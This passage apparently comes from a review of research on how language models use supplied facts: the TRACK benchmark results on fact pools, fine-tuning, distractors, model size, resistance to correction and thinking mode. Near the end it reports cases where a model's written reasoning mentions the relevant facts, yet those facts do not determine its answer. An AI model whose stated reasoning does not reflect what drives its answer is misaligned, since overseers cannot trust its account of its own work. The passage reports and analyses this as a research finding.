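| Qwen-3 8B | MeLLo | 10.6 | 11.5 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Fine-tuning | 9.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
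| Qwen-3 8B | Fine-tuning | 10.4 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 4.1 |

Pooling the facts made appending much less effective for the Qwen models, but GPT-4.1-mini lost nothing. Llama-3.2 11B also looks stable, but only because it had barely used the facts before pooling. Pooling hardly changed most scores in CODE and MATH, probably because the facts had added little there. In MATH, however, GPT-4.1-mini was the one model that had clearly gained from supplied facts, and its score fell from 86.4% to 81.7% with the largest pool, close to its closed-book score of 79.3%.

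Feng and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models struggle to attend to the right facts among so many irrelevant ones. The similar wording of the facts may make this harder. WIKI has about 2,000 facts built from 34 sentence templates, so a full pool can contain dozens of sentences such as "The chief executive officer of X is Y" that differ only in the names. For a multi-hop question, the model also must find one fact before it knows which name to look for next. GPT-4.1-mini probably had an easier task because it had fewer gaps and so a shorter pool.

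MeLLo improved as its store grew, even though the small store already contained every fact that probing had marked as missing. A larger store should only add more chances to retrieve the wrong fact, as happened in the original tests of MeLLo. Some questions may share facts, so the pool may supply missing facts that the lenient probing failed to mark. MeLLo's best score was still less than half of what the same model achieved with the whole pool appended to its prompt, so the improvement is no reason to prefer MeLLo to a long prompt.

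With fine-tuning, a larger pool of facts also means a longer training run. Qwen-3 8B seems to have learned something from training on the facts for 100 questions, since its score nearly doubled, but training on the facts for all 500 brought its score below the closed-book baseline.

The zeros for Qwen-3 4B suggest that training damaged more than its memory. If it had only failed to learn the new facts, it would still have answered some questions from what it knew before, as it did closed-book (7.7%). Its CODE score also fell from 24.7% closed-book to zero with the largest pool, while its MATH score stayed at 66.2%. Training on so many short sentences may have taught it to reply in the same style, without reasoning steps or a program. The paper doesn't show the replies, so this is a guess.

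### A few similar facts can do as much harm

Even a few distractors in a prompt can mislead a model. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the changed facts for one MQuAKE question at a time, along with other facts that a retriever had picked out. The paper gives conflicting counts of these distractors, but there were at most four for each relevant fact. On four-step questions, the distractors cut the accuracy of EditCoT, an earlier method, from 67.5% to 30.1%.

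Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model to handle such prompts. Each training example demonstrates restating the new facts, judging whether each one is relevant and deciding which to apply before answering the question. The table shows the results when they removed parts of the training data.

| Training data | No distractors | Most distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 93.8% | 87.5% |
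| Full reasoning, but no examples with distractors | 93.5% | 86.2% |
| Reasoning without the decision to apply or ignore | 87.8% | 73.7% |
| Final answer only | 92.0% | 38.4% |

The model trained only on final answers did almost as well as the others until distractors appeared, so a test without them would not have revealed its main weakness. The written decision about each fact mattered a lot, but practice with distractors added little. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of question. On a separate set of arithmetic questions, distractors lowered the scores of both this method and EditCoT by only about two points, which fits the flat scores in the MATH part of TRACK.

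Distractors are only one reason models do badly on such tests. For *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the supporting passages of existing multi-hop questions so that every step led to an invented answer. They then added passages that led away from the correct chain at different steps. The tested models had to answer from the text alone, and the score is the share of answers that matched the reference exactly.

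| Supporting text | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 35.0% | 59.1% |
| Invented answers | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| Invented answers and distractors | 19.3% | 47.7% |

The invented answers lowered both models' scores more than the distractors did. (Elsewhere the paper gives Gemini's final score as 44.3%, which would double the drop from distractors but still leave it smaller than the drop from invented answers.) Scores were also lower on questions with more steps. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, fell from 34.8% with two steps to 20.5% with four. But each extra step also added another misleading chain, so these scores don't show how much of the drop came from the longer reasoning.

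### When a small model is enough

When the prompt contained only the needed facts, the smallest Qwen-3 model did at least as well on WIKI as the largest. When it contained the facts for all 500 questions, the smallest scored 22.2% and the largest 51.5%. A large model is apparently needed to find the relevant facts in a long list, but not to put a few supplied facts in order.

This comparison is not quite fair, because Feng and colleagues gave each model the facts it lacked. The smallest model lacked the most facts, so its prompt stated more of each chain, which made the single questions easier. Its full pool was probably also the longest. Larger size also didn't always help, since Qwen-3 4B did slightly better than Qwen-3 8B with every pool on WIKI. Still, an operator who can select the right facts in advance may not need the larger model for questions like these.

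The Llama models' scores on WIKI, by contrast, rose with size even when the prompt contained only the needed facts, from 1.1% for the 1B model to 7.3% for 3B and 13.1% for 11B. Without any supplied facts (closed-book), the same models scored 0.9%, 5.3% and 12.5%. The facts therefore added no more than two points at any size, and the larger models did better mainly because they already knew more or reasoned better.

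In MATH, too, larger models scored higher mostly because they were already better at mathematics. With appended facts, the three Qwen-3 models had Holistic Pass scores of 49.2%, 62.3% and 70.7%, from smallest to largest, and their closed-book scores were within two points of these. A larger model is therefore a reasonable choice for difficult calculations, but TRACK gives little reason to think that it makes better use of supplied steps.

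### Do larger models resist correction more?

The idea that larger models cling more to memory goes back at least to the T5 experiments by Longpre and colleagues in 2021. Later studies also find more remembered answers in larger models, but such a result can have two causes. If K is the share of facts that a model knows and R the share of those that it keeps when the prompt contradicts them, then

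share of remembered answers = K × R.

Suppose a small model knows 30% of the facts in a test and a large one knows 60%, and each still gives its remembered answer for half of the facts it knows after being shown a contradicting one (R = 50%). The large model then gives remembered answers on 30% of the test and the small one on 15%, although the two are equally hard to correct on facts they know. To show that size makes a model more resistant, R would have to rise with size.

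The largest recent comparison, by Fouilhé and colleagues, suggests that K accounts for much of the effect. Across 31 models, the rank correlation between size and remembered answers was 0.53 (1 would mean that every larger model gave more of them). Knowledge also grew with size. With no false statement in the prompt, the share of correct answers rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, and from 28% to 64% in the basic Qwen3 models.

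The correlation with size was also stronger for facts that small models tend not to have learned. It was 0.81 for book authors. For capitals and official languages, which nearly all models above about 1.4 billion weights had learned well, it was 0.48 and 0.43. Some resistance may remain after accounting for what the models had learned, but the study doesn't calculate R separately.

Wording had a much larger effect than size. Even Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, gave the remembered capital between 2.1% and 95.2% of the time, depending on how the prompt ended. Ranking models by resistance using only one wording would be badly misleading.

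Results from current commercial models don't show a simple link between capability and resistance either. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments with false sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accepted a lone contrary sentence more often than Llama 4 Maverick did. The makers of the first two don't publish the models' sizes. After the models had given their own answers, the odds that they accepted the correction fell by 31% to 40% for every 2.7-fold increase in views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

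Model size could matter indirectly. A larger model has learned more facts thoroughly, so more of its facts may be hard to correct once it has committed to an answer. If so, it is more useful for an operator to know how strongly the model holds a particular belief, which probing can measure, than how many weights it has.

Models can score low on unfamiliar text for reasons other than resistance to new facts. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia passages on famous topics with invented ones. They kept the logic the same, so the dead and injured, for example, still added up to the total casualties. On questions whose answers had changed, all nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse with the invented versions. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost 7 points on the ones that required reasoning.

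When the models failed, however, they rarely gave the answer from the real passage. Familiar material seems to make reasoning easier even when the model isn't recalling the answer. This may explain part of the loss that Yun and colleagues found with invented answers, since their rewritten passages also contained unfamiliar names. A test of resistance should therefore count how often a model returns to its old answer, not just how often it is wrong.

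Larger models may gain more from supplied text when it doesn't contradict what they have learned. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights and gave them retrieved passages. On most tests, the passages improved the likelihood of the correct answer more in smaller models. On multiple-choice questions, however, larger models usually gained more in accuracy.

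### What longer reasoning does to the scores

The prompts in TRACK already ask for step-by-step answers. To test longer reasoning, Feng and colleagues turned on the thinking mode of the Qwen-3 models, which makes a model write out a long train of thought before replying. They also compared GPT-4.1-mini with o4-mini, a separate OpenAI model built for longer reasoning, because the two seemed to have the same knowledge. Other differences between these two models may also have affected the comparison. The table shows the results when the prompt contained only the needed facts.

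| Model | Part | Right answers: standard | Right answers: longer reasoning | Holistic Pass: standard | Holistic Pass: longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | WIKI | 90.9% | 51.2% | 83.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen-3 4B | WIKI | 94.1% | 63.4% | 80.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen-3 8B | WIKI | 91.6% | 93.7% | 77.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini | WIKI | 93.7% | 93.8% | 70.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | MATH | 57.6% | 75.6% | 49.2% | 7.1% |
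| Qwen-3 4B | MATH | 74.2% | 87.5% | 62.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B | MATH | 87.0% | 82.2% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini | MATH | 98.7% | 98.7% | 86.4% | 87.2% |

Longer reasoning improved the Holistic Pass score on WIKI in the OpenAI pair. Replies from o4-mini contained all the required facts more often than those from GPT-4.1-mini, but o4-mini gave the right answer no more often.

The smaller Qwen models show the opposite in MATH, where thinking produced more right answers and far lower Holistic Pass. The scoring can explain this. Take a problem used in TRACK's instructions, in which three pencils and an eraser cost $1.24, five pencils and an eraser cost $1.82, and the model has to find the price of a pencil in cents. The list of required facts has four entries:

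1. The two equations are 3p + e = 1.24 and 5p + e = 1.82.
2. Subtracting the first from the second eliminates e.
3. This gives 2p = 0.58, so p = 0.29.
4. Multiplying by 100 converts dollars to cents.

A thinking model may work through all of this and then reply only that a pencil costs 29 cents. If the judge sees only the reply, the answer passes but the reasoning fails. The paper doesn't state whether the judge also saw the thinking text. Including that text would probably have helped, because the judge goes by the reasoning's final conclusion. For example, the judge's instructions pass a reply that first names Sunak as prime minister and later corrects this to Starmer.

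Short replies may not be the whole explanation. Of the MATH replies by Qwen-3 1.7B that contained every required fact, only about 37% had the right answer, compared with about 85% of its other MATH replies. One possible reason is the limit of 8,192 tokens per response, since a model that reached it could have written many correct steps but no final answer.

The scoring of written steps also can't explain the results on WIKI, where the two smaller Qwen models gave far fewer right answers with thinking on. Their reasoning may have led them back to what they had learned before, as happened to some models with altered puzzles, or they may have run out of space for output. Neither explanation can be confirmed without the text the models wrote. Operators of small models should therefore compare the number of right answers with thinking on and off before paying for the longer output.

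### Longer reasoning over a crowded prompt

The results of Feng and colleagues don't support their suggestion that longer reasoning copes better with distractors. With thinking on, Qwen-3 8B's Holistic Pass on WIKI fell from 73.6% when it was given one question's facts to 11.2% when it was given the facts for all 500 questions. Without thinking, it fell only to 51.5%. The scores of o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1-mini, which is not one, both stayed almost level. The paper reports only Holistic Pass for the pools of facts, so it's unclear how many of the thinking model's answers became wrong and how many were right but had incomplete steps.

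Irrelevant text in a prompt can also shorten a model's reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays in front of difficult mathematics and science problems. The models identified the extracts as irrelevant but generally wrote much less reasoning. On the science problems, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning by about two thirds, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned slightly less and lost no accuracy.

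Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the model first reached an answer, when models often check their work. To test whether extra text in the prompt caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and had the model continue it under different prompts. The model stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt had no extra text, and in 46% when it had about 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

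A long list of facts could also make the Qwen models in TRACK check less, which would make it easier for them to miss the relevant sentence or start from the wrong person. But the accuracy losses in the experiments that showed this effect were mostly far smaller than Qwen-3 8B's fall of more than 60 points, so reduced checking is at best part of the explanation. The training results from Wu and colleagues suggest that what a model writes about each fact matters more than how long it reasons.

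Turning on thinking doesn't generally make models reject supplied facts. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested eight models on 200 factual questions accompanied by false sentences, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on and off. When told to use only the document, every model accepted the false sentence at least 95% of the time. Each question depended on one fact, so the questions don't test whether longer reasoning helps or hurts over a chain of reasoning steps.

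The same study gives a reason to be cautious about scores based on written reasoning. Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different prompts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted under one prompt that Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, was a politician, and rejected this under another. Both times its reasoning mentioned his astronomy, a comet he helped to discover and his guitar teaching. The average textual similarity was 0.78 for reasoning that led to opposite answers, 0.82 for reasoning that led to the same answer and 0.14 for reasoning about unrelated questions.

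High similarity is partly expected, because two texts about the same person share most of their words even if one adds "not". But the example shows that a model can mention all the relevant facts without those facts determining its answer. Full Knowledge Entailment checks only whether the facts are there. An operator can test whether a model relies on a supplied fact by changing only that fact in the prompt and checking whether the answer changes with it.
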